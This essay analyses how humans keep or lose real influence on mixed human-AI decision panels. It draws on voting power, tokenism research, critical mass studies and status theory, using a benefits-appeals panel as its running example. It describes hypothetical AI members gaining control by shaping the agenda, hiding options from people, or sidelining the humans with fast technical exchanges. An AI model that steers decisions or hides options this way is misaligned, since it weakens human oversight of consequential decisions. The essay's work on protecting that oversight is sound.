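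Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also identify three ways humans lose influence. An institution can remove humans from decisions, include AI systems among the deciders, or let AI systems control the agenda by shaping which options people see.

The first two routes both make the caseworkers' votes pivotal less often. If each AI member votes by coin toss, the two caseworkers together are pivotal in 55% of cases. Replacing one caseworker with an AI member cuts the remaining human's share to 27%. Keeping both and adding two AI seats, with six of eleven votes then needed, cuts the pair's share only to 49%. The third route, agenda control, changes none of these figures. If an AI system drafts the options and offers only "stop the benefit" or "halve the benefit", the caseworkers may cast pivotal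 votes without anyone proposing to telephone the employer. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) calls agenda control the subtlest of the three because people never learn which options an AI system left out.

In the model, the erosion ends in a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. To guard against this, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure.

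A minimum of this kind needs careful wording, because a head count can look healthy when the humans have no influence. The nine-seat panel has 126 minimal coalitions. Only 21 consist entirely of AI members, so the other 105, or 83%, include at least one human. Those figures stay the same even if all seven AI members run on one model and always vote alike, because they count seats rather than independent judgments. If that model is counted as one decider, however, it forms the only minimal coalition, which is the end state.

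The humans may also fail to judge for themselves. Two caseworkers who read only the AI members' summary and always vote with the majority would be in every winning coalition. They would pass any test of human presence without changing any decision. Boudreaux suggests watching other signs, including how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. These come closer to measuring scrutiny, although a count of overrides also includes false objections. He sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, for the same reason that some four-eyes checks keep the two reviewers' judgments separate.

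### Different rules for the same nine seats

Some voting rules give the caseworkers power even over seven identical AI members. The table compares six rules for deciding whether to uphold a refusal, again assuming that the caseworkers vote together. The last column also assumes that the refusal is correct, that both caseworkers support it, and that each AI member independently votes for it with probability 0.9.

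| Votes needed to uphold a refusal | Caseworkers pivotal, AI members 50% likely to vote yes | Caseworkers pivotal, AI members 90% likely to vote yes | Caseworkers pivotal if all seven AI members vote alike | Correct refusals that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (5 of 9) | 55% | 2.6% | Never | 0.02% |
| Two-thirds (6 of 9) | 44% | 15% | Never | 0.3% |
| Three-quarters (7 of 9) | 22% | 50% | Never | 2.6% |
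| 8 of 9 | 6% | 85% | Whenever the seven vote yes | 15% |
| Unanimity (9 of 9) | 1% | 48% | Whenever the seven vote yes | 52% |
| 5 of 9, including at least one human | 77% | 99.98% | Whenever the seven vote yes | 0.02% |

The common supermajority rules, two-thirds and three-quarters, can't stop seven AI members who vote together, because seven votes meet both thresholds. They help when the AI members disagree. To block a refusal, the caseworkers need to win over one AI member under a three-quarters rule, two under a two-thirds rule, and three under a simple majority.

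If a decision requires eight of nine votes, the AI members need at least one human's vote, but any two AI members can also block the decision. Under unanimity, any one of them can. If the AI members err independently, unanimity would defeat more than half of the correct refusals. If they all run on one model, it would defeat only 10%, but their seven approvals would then be little stronger as evidence than one. Li and Hai show that correlated errors weaken unanimity in this way, and that nearly unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a moderate majority if AI members err together more on bad cases than on good ones.

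More generally, Li and Hai advise choosing the threshold by how much harm each kind of mistake does, with stricter rules where wrong approvals do more harm. Across their committees, doing this and allowing for correlated errors reduced expected losses by about 16% compared with simple majority voting. Most of the reduction came from weighing the harm of each kind of mistake. The committees had no human members, so the result supports choosing a threshold carefully but doesn't show how people would vote under one.

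Requiring a majority to include at least one human is more precise than setting a high threshold, because it lets the two caseworkers block a decision together without letting any two AI members do the same. The four-country condition similarly gave Luxembourg a role that its single vote could not. The human-inclusion rule is easily the best in the table on the measure of pivotal votes.

The weakness of needing only one human vote is that either caseworker can supply it. In the payslip case, the caseworker who noticed the wrong date of birth would still lose if her colleague sided with the AI members. If each caseworker independently objects to 20% of the bad refusals that all seven AI members support, both will object to only 4%, and only those will be stopped. Requiring both caseworkers to approve, as the two-person check on biometric matches does, would stop 36%. But if each caseworker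 also wrongly objects to 5% of correct refusals, the pair would block about 10% of them, compared with 0.25% when one approval is enough. These figures don't measure whether new employees would dare to use a veto, and a voting rule may also affect who speaks in the discussion.

The effect of every rule in the table depends on what happens when a vote fails. Here the claimant keeps her benefit if the vote fails, so a demanding rule protects her. If the law instead required seven votes to overturn a refusal, the same threshold would make the agency's mistakes harder to correct. Seven AI members who had all trusted the payroll database could then leave her without rent money by voting no. A rule that required a human vote to overturn any refusal would be even worse for her if a caseworker had misread the payslip.

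## Tokens: one or two members among many

A voting rule determines how many colleagues the caseworkers have to win over, but their influence also depends on whether someone who is one of only two humans on a panel will speak up, and whether the others will take her seriously. Research on these last two questions goes back to the 1950s, and most of it is about women working among men, or one person who disagrees with everyone else.

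### Kanter's saleswomen

In the 1970s the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied a large corporation, which she called Indsco, that had recently begun to bring women into management. She focused on a sales force of 300 people, 20 of whom were women. In *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life* (1977), she argued that much of what these women experienced came from being rare, and that anyone equally rare among their colleagues would experience the same.

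Kanter sorted groups into four types. A uniform group has only one kind of member. In a skewed group, the minority makes up no more than about 15%, and Kanter called the people in the minority tokens and those in the majority dominants. A tilted group has a larger minority, of perhaps 35%, and a balanced group is between 60:40 and an even split. A board of eight AI systems and one human would be skewed. The benefits panel, where two of the nine members are human, falls between skewed and tilted, so on Kanter's theory the caseworkers should feel the pressures on tokens somewhat less than a lone human would.

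The first of these pressures comes from visibility. A token stands out, and so attracts more attention than any one dominant does. In an experiment Kanter drew on, people watching a film of a group paid more attention to a lone Black man among white people than to any of the white men. When the group was mixed, they paid equal attention to its Black and white members. This attention puts tokens under pressure to perform, because others treat each success or failure as evidence about the whole category. Kanter found that tokens responded by either overachieving or underachieving, according to Zimmer's *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace* (1988).

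Kanter called the second pressure polarization. When a token arrives, the dominants become more aware of what they have in common and exaggerate how different the newcomer is. Hewstone, Crisp and colleagues (2006), in *Tokens in the Tower*, explain that dominants then emphasise their own culture, remind tokens of the difference and leave them out of informal networks. A token can accept being an outsider or try to become an insider, but an insider gives up the support of other tokens to gain that of the dominants.

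Kanter called the third pressure assimilation. Dominants distort what they see of a token to fit a stereotype they already hold. They may mistake one token for another, or expect a token to behave like the average member of her category. Fighting the stereotype is tiring, and most of the women at Indsco settled into one of four familiar roles, which Kanter called the mother, the pet, the seductress and the iron maiden.

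Each of these pressures could weaken scrutiny at a different step. A token left out of informal conversations is less likely to notice a fault, and a token who feels watched may keep quiet about one she notices. If she does speak, colleagues who have typecast her may not listen.

Later studies found much of what Kanter described. MacCorquodale and Jensen (1993) surveyed 112 lawyers in southern Arizona in *Women in the Law*. Women were more likely than men to say that people asked whether they were lawyers, used their first names, or complimented their appearance rather than their achievements. But comparing women with men can't show whether this treatment was due to the women's small numbers or their gender.

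### Small numbers or low status

Zimmer objected that Kanter's own study had no senior women in balanced groups for comparison, because women in senior jobs at Indsco were a small minority wherever Kanter observed them. Kanter meant her theory to apply to any small minority, so one way to test it is to look at men in jobs that women usually do.

Men in mostly female professions did rather well. In the figures Zimmer collected, men held only 1% of nursing jobs but were heavily overrepresented among nursing directors. They were 15% of elementary school teachers and 79% of principals. One male nurse said that doctors singled him out as the most competent nurse and told him about patients who weren't his. In another study, only 10% of male social workers reported problems with female colleagues. The sociologist Christine Williams later found the same pattern in nursing, teaching, librarianship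 and social work, where employers often moved men quickly into management. She called this the "glass escalator", according to The Society Pages, a sociology website.

A study of schoolteachers separated number from status more directly, by looking at groups that varied in both sex and race. Lower-status tokens in a higher-status group were less committed to their work and more alienated, but higher-status tokens in a lower-status group were not. Hewstone and colleagues describe two further factors that the psychologist Janice Yoder identified: whether people consider the job suitable for someone of the token's sex, and whether the token is among the first to enter it. Yoder concluded from the existing studies that women in jobs considered unsuitable for women experienced Kanter's three pressures, while men in jobs considered unsuitable for men did not.

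Kanter had allowed for some of this. She wrote that the consequences could depend on the kinds of people involved and their history with the dominants, although Zimmer complains that she never built this into the theory. She also cited a study of male nurses whose female colleagues isolated them but sometimes deferred to them. Kanter thought this deference could be "a patronizing reminder of difference".

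There is also some evidence that numbers matter in themselves. At a law school where 20% of students were women, the women had lower grades than the men, spoke less in class and thought more about leaving. Women did better on these measures at a school where they were 33% of students, but the first school was elite and the second was not, which could explain the difference. *Strength in numbers?* surveyed 87 police officers in an agency where just over 17% of patrol officers were women. Men and women gave similar answers about two of Kanter's three pressures. That fits her prediction of fewer problems above 15%, but the survey did not include an agency with a smaller share of women for comparison.

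Hewstone and colleagues ran two studies among academics. In the first, both men and women saw women as more alike than men, especially where women were scarcer. None of the other measures varied with the proportions of men and women. In the second, which covered a wider range of departments, people rated their own sex as having less influence and status when it made up a smaller share.

Whether being a token is a burden or an advantage therefore seems to depend on status, and being one of only a few can make the burden heavier. For a human on a panel of AI systems, it could be either. The caseworker has a legal status that no AI member has, but she is also the newest person in the building.

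### One voice against a unanimous group

The psychologist Solomon Asch studied disagreement in groups where nobody differed in status or category. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), he described asking groups of male students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one student in each group were working with him, and they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The real participant, who answered near the end, agreed with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time. People who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time.

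Some of those who gave in told Asch they had concluded that they were wrong and the others were right. In terms of the earlier formula, they failed to notice the fault. Others noticed it but did not speak up because they did not want to spoil his results. About a quarter of participants never gave in.

Increasing the majority beyond three people made little difference. One opponent had little effect, two produced errors 13.6% of the time, and three produced errors 31.8% of the time, nearly as often as larger groups did. Unanimity mattered far more than size. When one other member gave the right answer, participants made only about a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell, to 9%, when an ally disagreed with the majority by choosing an even worse line. But if the ally joined the majority halfway through, errors rose to their former level.

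This is a good argument for requiring two human seats instead of one, since the second caseworker's support may make the first more willing to speak. But the second has to disagree with the majority out loud. *Duo status* (2008), a chapter on minorities of two, argues that two tokens face more pressure from the majority, and from each other, than minorities of other sizes do. If Kanter was right about insiders, one caseworker may win acceptance by siding against the other, which would leave the lone objector worse off than if she had no human colleague.

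Asch's participants only had to hold on to their own judgment, but a member who wants to change a decision must also persuade the others. In 1969, Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux placed two accomplices in groups with four real participants and showed everyone blue slides. When the accomplices called every slide green, the real participants answered "green" 8.4% of the time, compared with 0.25% in groups without accomplices. When the accomplices called only two-thirds of the slides green, the figure was 1.25%.

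A minority of two can therefore influence a majority if it is consistent, but the effect was small even in a laboratory where the majority had nothing to lose. The minority was also wrong about the slides, which were blue, and its consistency helped it mislead people. A caseworker who raises the same objection in every case might likewise persuade the panel, whether or not the objection is sound.

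The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thought dissent could be useful even when the dissenters were wrong. In 1983 she and Joel Wachtler asked groups of six to find a simple figure hidden inside more complicated ones. Some members were working with the researchers and gave rehearsed answers. The real participants tended to copy these members when they formed a majority of four. They copied a minority of two less, but found more correct solutions that nobody had suggested, whether or not the minority's answers were right.

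If this happened on the benefits panel, a caseworker with a mistaken suspicion about the payslip might still lead someone to phone the employer. The catch rate as defined earlier would not count this benefit, because another member would get the credit for finding the fault. The benefit depends on members reconsidering the case after hearing her, so it would disappear if the AI members had fixed their votes before the discussion.

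Dissent also seems to work better when it is sincere. In a 2001 experiment by Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, people who faced a genuine dissenter produced more and better solutions than those who faced someone playing devil's advocate. A rule that orders the human member to argue against every proposal might therefore lead to objections but not much thought.

### Juries and judges

Outside the laboratory, two studies of American courts suggest that a single member can change important decisions. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010) examined more than 700 felony trials in Florida between 2000 and 2010. Because lawyers help choose jurors, simply comparing juries with and without Black members could mislead. The researchers instead compared the pools the lawyers chose from, which varied in make-up from day to day largely by chance.

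When the jury pool was entirely white, juries convicted 81% of Black defendants and 66% of white defendants. The gap was 16 percentage points after adjusting for other differences between the trials. When the pool had at least one Black member, juries convicted 71% of Black defendants and 73% of white defendants, and the gap disappeared.

The Black member of the pool did not always end up on the jury. Some of the effect may have come from the lawyers, who could reject only a limited number of people and may have used those rejections differently. The study also has no independent record of who was guilty, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate or a false objection rate. It does show that one person's presence can remove a large difference in how a body treats two groups.

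Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010), in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, studied whether men on federal appeals courts vote differently when a woman is on the panel. These courts usually decide cases by majority vote of three judges. Because the same case can't be run twice, they matched men's votes on mixed panels with votes by similar men in similar cases on all-male panels. The matching took account of the judges' politics, because women on these courts were on average considerably more liberal.

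"Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging" examined 13 areas of law and found consistent effects of a judge's sex in only one, sex discrimination at work. There, male judges were about 10 percentage points less likely than female judges to favour the person alleging discrimination. Men who sat with a woman were also significantly more likely to favour that person than men who sat only with men.

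Boyd and colleagues think the explanation is information. Many women have direct experience of discrimination at work, and male judges may find a female colleague's knowledge of it more credible than their own. If female judges were acting as representatives of women, their votes would also differ from men's in cases about abortion and sexual harassment, and the men sitting with them would have no particular reason to change their minds. A female judge may not have to argue, since her vote or presence may be enough of a signal.

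The jurors and judges had several advantages that the caseworkers lack. Florida requires a unanimous verdict, so a single juror can block a conviction. A judge on a panel of three needs to persuade only one colleague, while the two caseworkers need to persuade three AI members. A woman on a three-judge panel also makes up a third of it, too large a share to count as a token on Kanter's scale. Jurors are equal in rank, hear the same evidence and go home after the trial. Federal judges are appointed for life. The caseworkers have a summary of the file, and their employer can dismiss them at the end of probation.

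The lack of any effect in the other 12 areas of law suggests that a member who differs from the rest will change the others' votes only where the difference brings knowledge that they lack and are willing to trust. A human member who has spent years as a caseworker helping people with payroll errors might have such knowledge, but one who started a few months ago probably knows little about the subject that the AI members would trust over their own knowledge.

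### Kanter's pressures among AI members

Applying Kanter's theory to a human among AI systems is speculative. The dominants she studied were salesmen with friendships, careers and a culture to defend, and AI members may have nothing comparable. But some of what she described could arise in other ways.

A caseworker's visibility would probably come from the people who run the panel. If seven AI members vote alike in nearly every case, anyone who reads the voting record will see when she disagrees and how long she took. Her managers could then treat each mistaken objection as evidence that humans slow the panel down. A caseworker who expects this has a good reason to object only when she is certain. The agency could reduce the pressure by hiding individual votes from the managers who decide on her probation. To test whether the AI members would also give her extra attention, the agency could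 show them the same objection with and without a label saying that a human wrote it.

AI members seem less likely to exaggerate the contrast, since they have no lunches or golf games to exclude anyone from. They could still isolate the caseworkers by exchanging long technical messages faster than a person could read them. The caseworkers might also exaggerate the contrast. In the first of Hewstone and colleagues' studies, women in the minority distinguished more sharply between the sexes than men in the majority did. A caseworker who sees the AI members as a single alien bloc may stop trying to persuade them, even when two of them have doubts.

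Stereotyping of the human members is easier to imagine, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of generalisations about humans and machines. AI members might expect a human to contribute sympathy and leave the facts to them. They would then take her seriously on whether a claimant deserved more time to pay, but discount what she said about a date of birth. The agency could also push humans into this role itself, by describing their seats as the panel's "human touch" and sending the caseworkers only the hardship letters.

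The stereotype could also be flattering. Developers train many AI systems to follow people's instructions, and such a system might treat the caseworker more like a man on a hospital ward than like a saleswoman at Indsco. She could then stop both good and bad decisions more easily.

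## Critical mass: whether a certain number makes a minority count

The law could give the two caseworkers a third human colleague. According to the theory of critical mass, a minority begins to influence the rest of a group once it reaches a certain size, so the third human might make more difference than the second did.

The theory of critical mass predicts a jump in a minority's influence, with little change below some number of members and a lot just above it. Three allies are usually better than one, but that isn't enough to show a critical mass. If each new member added about the same amount of influence, no number would be special.

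People use "critical mass" to mean at least three different things. Some mean a fixed number, nearly always three, whatever the size of the group. Others mean a share, usually 25% to 35%, which they derive from Kanter's proportions. A minority that reaches either of these gets a proper hearing. Still others mean a tipping point, after which the whole group moves to the minority's position rather than just hearing it out.

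On a board of ten, three members are also 30%, so studies of ordinary company boards can hardly separate the effect of the number from the effect of the share. The difference would matter in a law about AI members, because AI seats are easy to add. If the law required three humans, the agency could expand its panel to 30 seats and still comply, with humans holding 10% of the votes.

### Boards with three women

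Much of the case for three comes from directors' own accounts. *Critical Mass on Corporate Boards* (Kramer, Konrad and Erkut, 2006) drew on interviews and discussions with 50 women directors, 12 chief executives and seven corporate secretaries from large American companies. Women who served alone said colleagues ignored them, left them out of some decision-making discussions, and heard whatever they said as the "woman's point of view". When there were two women and the men let drop a subject one of them had raised, the other could bring it up again, whether or not she agreed with her. But everyone remained conscious that they were women. When there were three, they often disagreed among themselves, so none could stand for all women, and colleagues began to treat them as individuals.

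These accounts are good evidence of how a third member might help, since the speakers were present, but weaker evidence that the third member caused the change. A company that appoints three women may already have been more willing to listen to them.

Torchia, Calabrò and colleagues (2010), in *Critical Mass Theory and Women Directors’ Contribution to Board Strategic Tasks*, tested whether three women make a critical mass on a board, using data from 317 Norwegian companies. They chose three partly because Asch had found that three opponents had nearly the full effect on a lone participant. Asch's three opponents were the majority, so his finding is an odd basis for a theory about minorities.

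The companies had boards of 6 to 12 people. Their chief executives rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much the board took part in setting and following up strategy. Boards with at least three women scored 0.74 points higher than the rest, about half a standard deviation, after the researchers controlled for company size, board size, meeting length and other factors. When they tested for one woman or two instead, they found no significant difference.

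The apparent jump between two and three women may not be real. If the researchers compared boards that had exactly two women with all other boards, including those with three or more, a steady rise could have produced the same result. The survey also covers only one period and relies on ratings from the executives whom the boards supervise, so it cannot show that the women caused the higher scores.

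Joecks, Pull and Vetter (2012), in *Gender Diversity in the Boardroom and Firm Performance*, tried to find the threshold in the data instead of assuming it. Across 151 listed German companies from 2000 to 2005, return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) averaged 9.6% where the supervisory board had no women, 7.7% where women held less than a fifth of the seats, and 12.3% where they held 20% to 40%. Their fitted curve was lowest at about 10% women and returned to the all-male level at about 30%, or roughly three women on a typical board.

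They call this result tentative because it did not hold up with other measures of performance or other statistical controls. Their finding about three women held up better. In one of their two main models, companies with two women on the board earned about 2 percentage points more than companies with one, and those with three or more earned about 5 points more than companies with one. But steps of 2 and 3 points are close to a straight line, and the top group may include boards with four or five women. Joecks and colleagues used the previous year's board to reduce the risk that good results had attracted the women, but a capable chair could still explain both the appointments and the profits.

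Corinne Post and Kris Byron pooled 140 studies of about 90,000 companies in 35 countries, according to Lehigh University's *Gender diversity a plus for corporate boards*. Byron told the Academy of Management, a scholarly association, that adding women had a positive effect on how boards monitored companies and took part in strategy, but was "neither wholly detrimental nor wholly beneficial" to financial performance. The link with accounting returns was positive, while the link with stock-market performance was close to zero. Pooling correlational studies makes the average more precise but cannot show causation, and the average effect of having more women is little evidence of whether the effect jumps when a board reaches three women.

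Profitability is weak evidence of scrutiny, since a company can be profitable even if its board catches no bad decisions. In *Gender and Board Activeness*, Schwartz-Ziv (2017) examined scrutiny more directly, using the confidential minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. Women made up about 37% of their directors. For each of 2,459 issues that the boards and their committees discussed, she recorded whether the board asked for more information and whether it took an initiative, such as proposing what to do next. Boards were at least 79% more likely to do these things when at least three women and three men attended. Women in particular were more active when at least two other women were present.

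Perhaps more women came to meetings where something needed questioning. To address this, Schwartz-Ziv used the fact that the companies paid directors a fee for each meeting, so a director had more reason to attend a board meeting if she also had a committee meeting that day. The committee timetable therefore predicted who would attend, and the pattern remained when Schwartz-Ziv used that prediction. This is reasonable evidence of cause if the timetable affected discussions only through attendance. That assumption may be wrong, because a company could schedule committees for the days with the heaviest agendas.

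Her results suggest that the number of women affects the "speak" step, but they do not show how many of the questions were worth asking. She got similar results when she defined a balanced board as 35% to 65% women, so her study cannot separate the effect of the number from that of the share either.

Other researchers put the threshold elsewhere or doubt that reaching it is enough. Warwick Business School's *More women in the C-suite produces more innovation* describes a survey of nearly 400 Danish companies in which the threshold was 1.7 women in top management, or two in practice. In *Seen and not heard*, Tilbury and Sealy (2024) question whether having three or more women on a board removes the barriers to their participation.

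### A quarter of the group

The best evidence for a tipping point comes from an online game. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) divided 194 people into 10 groups. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and both people in a pair typed a name for a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. They saw only their partner's choice, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

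The researchers then added people working for them, who always typed a different name. In five groups, this committed minority was less than 25%, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five, the minority was between 25% and 31%, and most of the other members switched in every group. In one pair of groups, the minorities differed by a single person, and only the larger one succeeded.

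Centola and colleagues explain the jump with a model in which people choose whichever name has worked best with their recent partners. Suppose someone remembers their last 12 partners and switches if at least seven of them used the new name. When the committed minority is 15% of the group, this happens by chance about 0.07% of the time. At 25%, it happens about 1.4% of the time, or roughly 20 times as often. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, which can lead others to switch too.

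Because the researchers controlled the size of the minority, this experiment can show that size caused the jump in the results. It does not show that 25% is the right figure for other groups. Previous estimates ranged from 10% to 40%, and Centola and colleagues stress that they do not expect a universal value. In their model, shifting people with longer memories takes a larger minority.

Agreeing on a name is also different from catching an error. A name for a face has no right answer, and the players wanted only to match, so seeing others switch was a good reason to switch too. A panel member who changed sides for that reason would not have examined the appeal. Tipping could therefore raise the false objection rate along with the catch rate. The minority in the game also had many rounds to repeat itself, but a panel normally decides an appeal once.

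The game is a better model for a panel's habits, such as whether members open the original documents before they vote. Habits come up in every case, and two or three people who always insist on the documents might eventually change what the others do, but only if the others learn from past meetings. An AI member that starts each case afresh with the same instructions has no memory of earlier meetings, so no number of humans could change its habits this way.

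### Five people and two voting rules

None of these studies varied the voting rule. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) varied both the rule and the number of women among 470 people in 94 groups of five. They randomly assigned people to groups with zero to five women and used dice to choose whether each group decided by majority or unanimously.

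The groups discussed how to share money that their members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. They could let everyone keep their own earnings, guarantee a minimum, or divide everything equally. After talking for 25 minutes on average, members voted by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track and afterwards asked everyone to name the most influential member.

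If all five members spoke equally, each would have 20% of the talking time. The table shows the average share per woman and per man in the mixed groups.

| Women in the group of five | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
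| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

In groups of five under majority rule, a lone woman spoke much less than the men. Three women still spoke less than the two men with them, even though the women had enough votes to decide the matter. The gap closed only when there were four women. If there was a critical mass for equal speaking time, it was above 60% of the group, far higher than the usual figure of 25% to 35%.

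Under unanimity, a lone woman spoke nearly as much as each of the men, and the gap was not statistically significant. Adding women did not help, because unanimity also protects men when they are few. A lone man among four women took 29% of the speaking time.

Influence followed a similar pattern. When women were in the minority, a woman came first or tied for first in the vote for most influential member in 13% of groups under majority rule and 25% under unanimity. No lone woman did so under majority rule. When women were in the majority, they did better under majority rule, with a woman coming first or tying in 73% of groups, compared with 53% under unanimity. Karpowitz and colleagues estimated that differences in speaking time accounted for about 59% of the joint effect of numbers and voting rule on the gap in influence.

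Interruptions seem to be part of the explanation. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found that when a group had few women and decided by majority rule, hostile interruptions of women outweighed supportive ones. Both the women themselves and others then saw them as less influential. When the group had to decide unanimously, or had many women, the balance was positive.

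Because groups were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that the effect of the number of women depends on the voting rule. The estimates for each combination are less precise, since each had only six to ten groups. The participants were strangers discussing a question of fairness with no correct answer. The researchers measured who seemed influential and did not test whether anyone had stopped a mistake.

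Changing the voting rule might do as much to get the caseworkers talking as hiring a third human would. A member whose consent the others need has a better reason to speak, and the others have a better reason to listen. But a unanimity rule would also give every AI member a veto. Requiring at least one human vote avoids that, but if one caseworker sides with the AI members, the other is in the same position as the lone woman under majority rule.

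### Acts instead of numbers

Some political scientists think counting members is the wrong approach altogether. Drude Dahlerup studied women in Scandinavian politics and found no fixed percentage at which things changed. In *From a Small to a Large Minority* (1988), she argued that people do not behave like particles in a chain reaction, and proposed looking for "critical acts". These are actions, such as recruiting more women or passing new laws, that considerably improve a minority's position and lead to further changes.

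Sarah Childs and Mona Lena Krook took the argument further in *Critical Mass Theory and Women's Political Representation* (2008) with the idea of "critical actors", who start proposals themselves or encourage others to, however few of them there are. They need not belong to the minority. Joecks and colleagues cite Childs and Krook among critics who find the usual range of 20% to 40% arbitrary, and for that reason looked for the threshold in their own data.

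On the benefits panel, a critical act might be a new procedure. Suppose the caseworker who was outvoted over the payslip persuades the agency to require a phone call to the employer before anyone stops a benefit because of a database match. That rule might prevent hundreds of mistakes, including some after she has left, even if she loses every vote for a year. The critical actor could also be an engineer who rewrites the AI members' instructions after reading her objection.

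One reply is that having more humans on a panel makes such acts more likely. If one caseworker in five would push for a change like this, a panel with one human has a 20% chance of including such a person. The chance rises to 36% with two humans, 49% with three and 59% with four. People may also be bolder in company, as the women directors in Schwartz-Ziv's study were more active when other women were present. This is a good argument for having more humans, but the chance doesn't jump at three.

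Another difficulty is that people tend to recognise a critical act only after it has worked. A law that requires three seats cannot also require the people who fill them to be brave or inventive. The theory of critical acts therefore helps more in explaining why one small minority succeeded than in deciding how many seats to create.

### Two, three or four humans in nine seats

The table applies the three versions to the benefits panel. The last two columns assume that a simple majority decides and that the humans vote together. The final column also assumes that each AI member independently votes to uphold the refusal with probability 0.9.

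| Humans | Share of seats | Fixed number (three) | Share (30%) | Tipping point (about 25%) | AI members they must persuade | How often their votes are pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | Not reached | Not reached | Unclear | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 33% | Reached | Reached | Reached | 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 44% | Reached | Reached | Reached | 1 | 41% |

Two humans may or may not be enough, because their share falls between the largest minority that failed in Centola and colleagues' study (21%) and the smallest that succeeded (25%). Three would fall just short if the threshold were 35%, the figure Schwartz-Ziv takes from Kanter.

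Under all three versions, the third human looks valuable, but the fourth adds more voting power. Even four humans cannot outvote five AI members that all vote alike. The most important threshold for voting is five humans, because the AI members then lose their majority. Critical mass can therefore help the humans only by changing what panel members say and whether anyone acts on it.

Some of what directors described to Kramer and colleagues could carry over. Having an ally should still help, because it mainly affects the humans. A caseworker who hears a colleague share her doubt about the payslip has less reason to think she misread it, whoever the other members are. Bringing up a dropped subject again could also help if the AI members respond differently to a second mention. If they have already fully considered the objection and rejected it, repeating it will give them nothing new.

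Shared work carries over most easily, although the board studies contain little evidence on it. If each caseworker has 20 minutes for every appeal, two who divide the appeals between them can spend 40 minutes on each, three can spend an hour, and four can spend 80 minutes. The extra time improves the chance of noticing a fault, again without any jump at three. But only one human then knows each file well, so she goes into the discussion without an ally who has read it.

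Whether adding humans would help each one be seen as an individual is harder to predict. AI members might accurately track what each caseworker has said and how often she was right, and then they would see even a lone human as an individual. Or they might give every human objection the same low weight, however many humans there were. A third human would probably do more to change how the agency's managers see the humans. With only one human on the panel, managers may blame humans in general for her mistakes, but with three they can see that one objects too readily and another hardly ever objects.

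People show that they are individuals largely by disagreeing with one another, which leaves fewer of them voting the same way. If three caseworkers all object to a refusal, they need to persuade two of the six AI members, but if they split two to one over the payslip, the two who object need to persuade three.

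## Being junior: rank, skill and silence

Extra human seats help less if everyone who fills them is junior. A member can be junior in rank, in skill at the task or in access to information. The caseworkers on the benefits panel are junior in all three ways because they are on probation, are new to appeals and work from summaries.

The agency could fix the problem of rank in an afternoon by making the caseworker who spotted the wrong date of birth chair of the panel. She would then outrank its seven AI members and decide when the discussion ends. But if one of them cited 40 earlier rulings on payroll matches, she still couldn't tell whether it had understood them. Giving her the file and time to read it would leave her better informed, but she would need years to gain the skill to judge such arguments.

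Much of the evidence on junior members comes from jobs that combine rank, experience and access to information in different ways. A first officer ranks below the captain and usually has less experience, but both see the same instruments. A nurse ranks below a surgeon but may know more about how the patient spent the night.

### How groups decide who is competent

Status characteristics theory explains how such differences turn into influence. The sociologists Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, partly to explain why people who join a jury or committee as formal equals soon have an unequal say. It applies to groups whose members share a task, want to do it well and think they should consider one another's views.

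According to the theory, members quickly form expectations about who will be good at the task, often without realising it. They use specific characteristics, such as skill at reading payslips, and diffuse ones, such as sex or occupation, which people associate with general competence. Members treat a diffuse difference as relevant unless something shows that it isn't, so the person with lower status has to prove it irrelevant. In a 1968 experiment by James Moore, students at a junior college judged ambiguous patterns with an unseen partner. They deferred to the partner more often if they thought she attended Stanford than if they thought she was still in high school, even when nobody had linked schooling to the task.

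Expectations then shape who gets asked for an opinion, who offers one, how the others rate it, and who gives way in a disagreement. They can also be self-confirming, since a member nobody consults has few chances to show her competence.

A later version of the theory adds a rule for combining characteristics. Each has a weight between 0 and 1, and further characteristics pointing the same way add less and less. Suppose that being new to appeals counts against the caseworker with a weight of 0.4, and being a human among computers also counts 0.4 against her. Her combined disadvantage is

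1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.64

If chairing the panel counts 0.3 in her favour, her overall standing is 0.3 − 0.64 = −0.34. These invented weights illustrate how a title can raise someone's standing without making her the group's equal.

The theory was not designed for groups that include AI systems, and AI members may not form expectations in this way. But the caseworker's own expectations could be enough to silence her. Deferring to more competent members is often sensible, but it does harm when she knows something better than they do, such as the date on a payslip that only she has opened.

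### First officers and captains

*A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994), a study by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers 37 airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. The NTSB identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's mistake. First officers made 54 of these failures, which occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70 cases, the unchallenged mistake was a cause of the accident.

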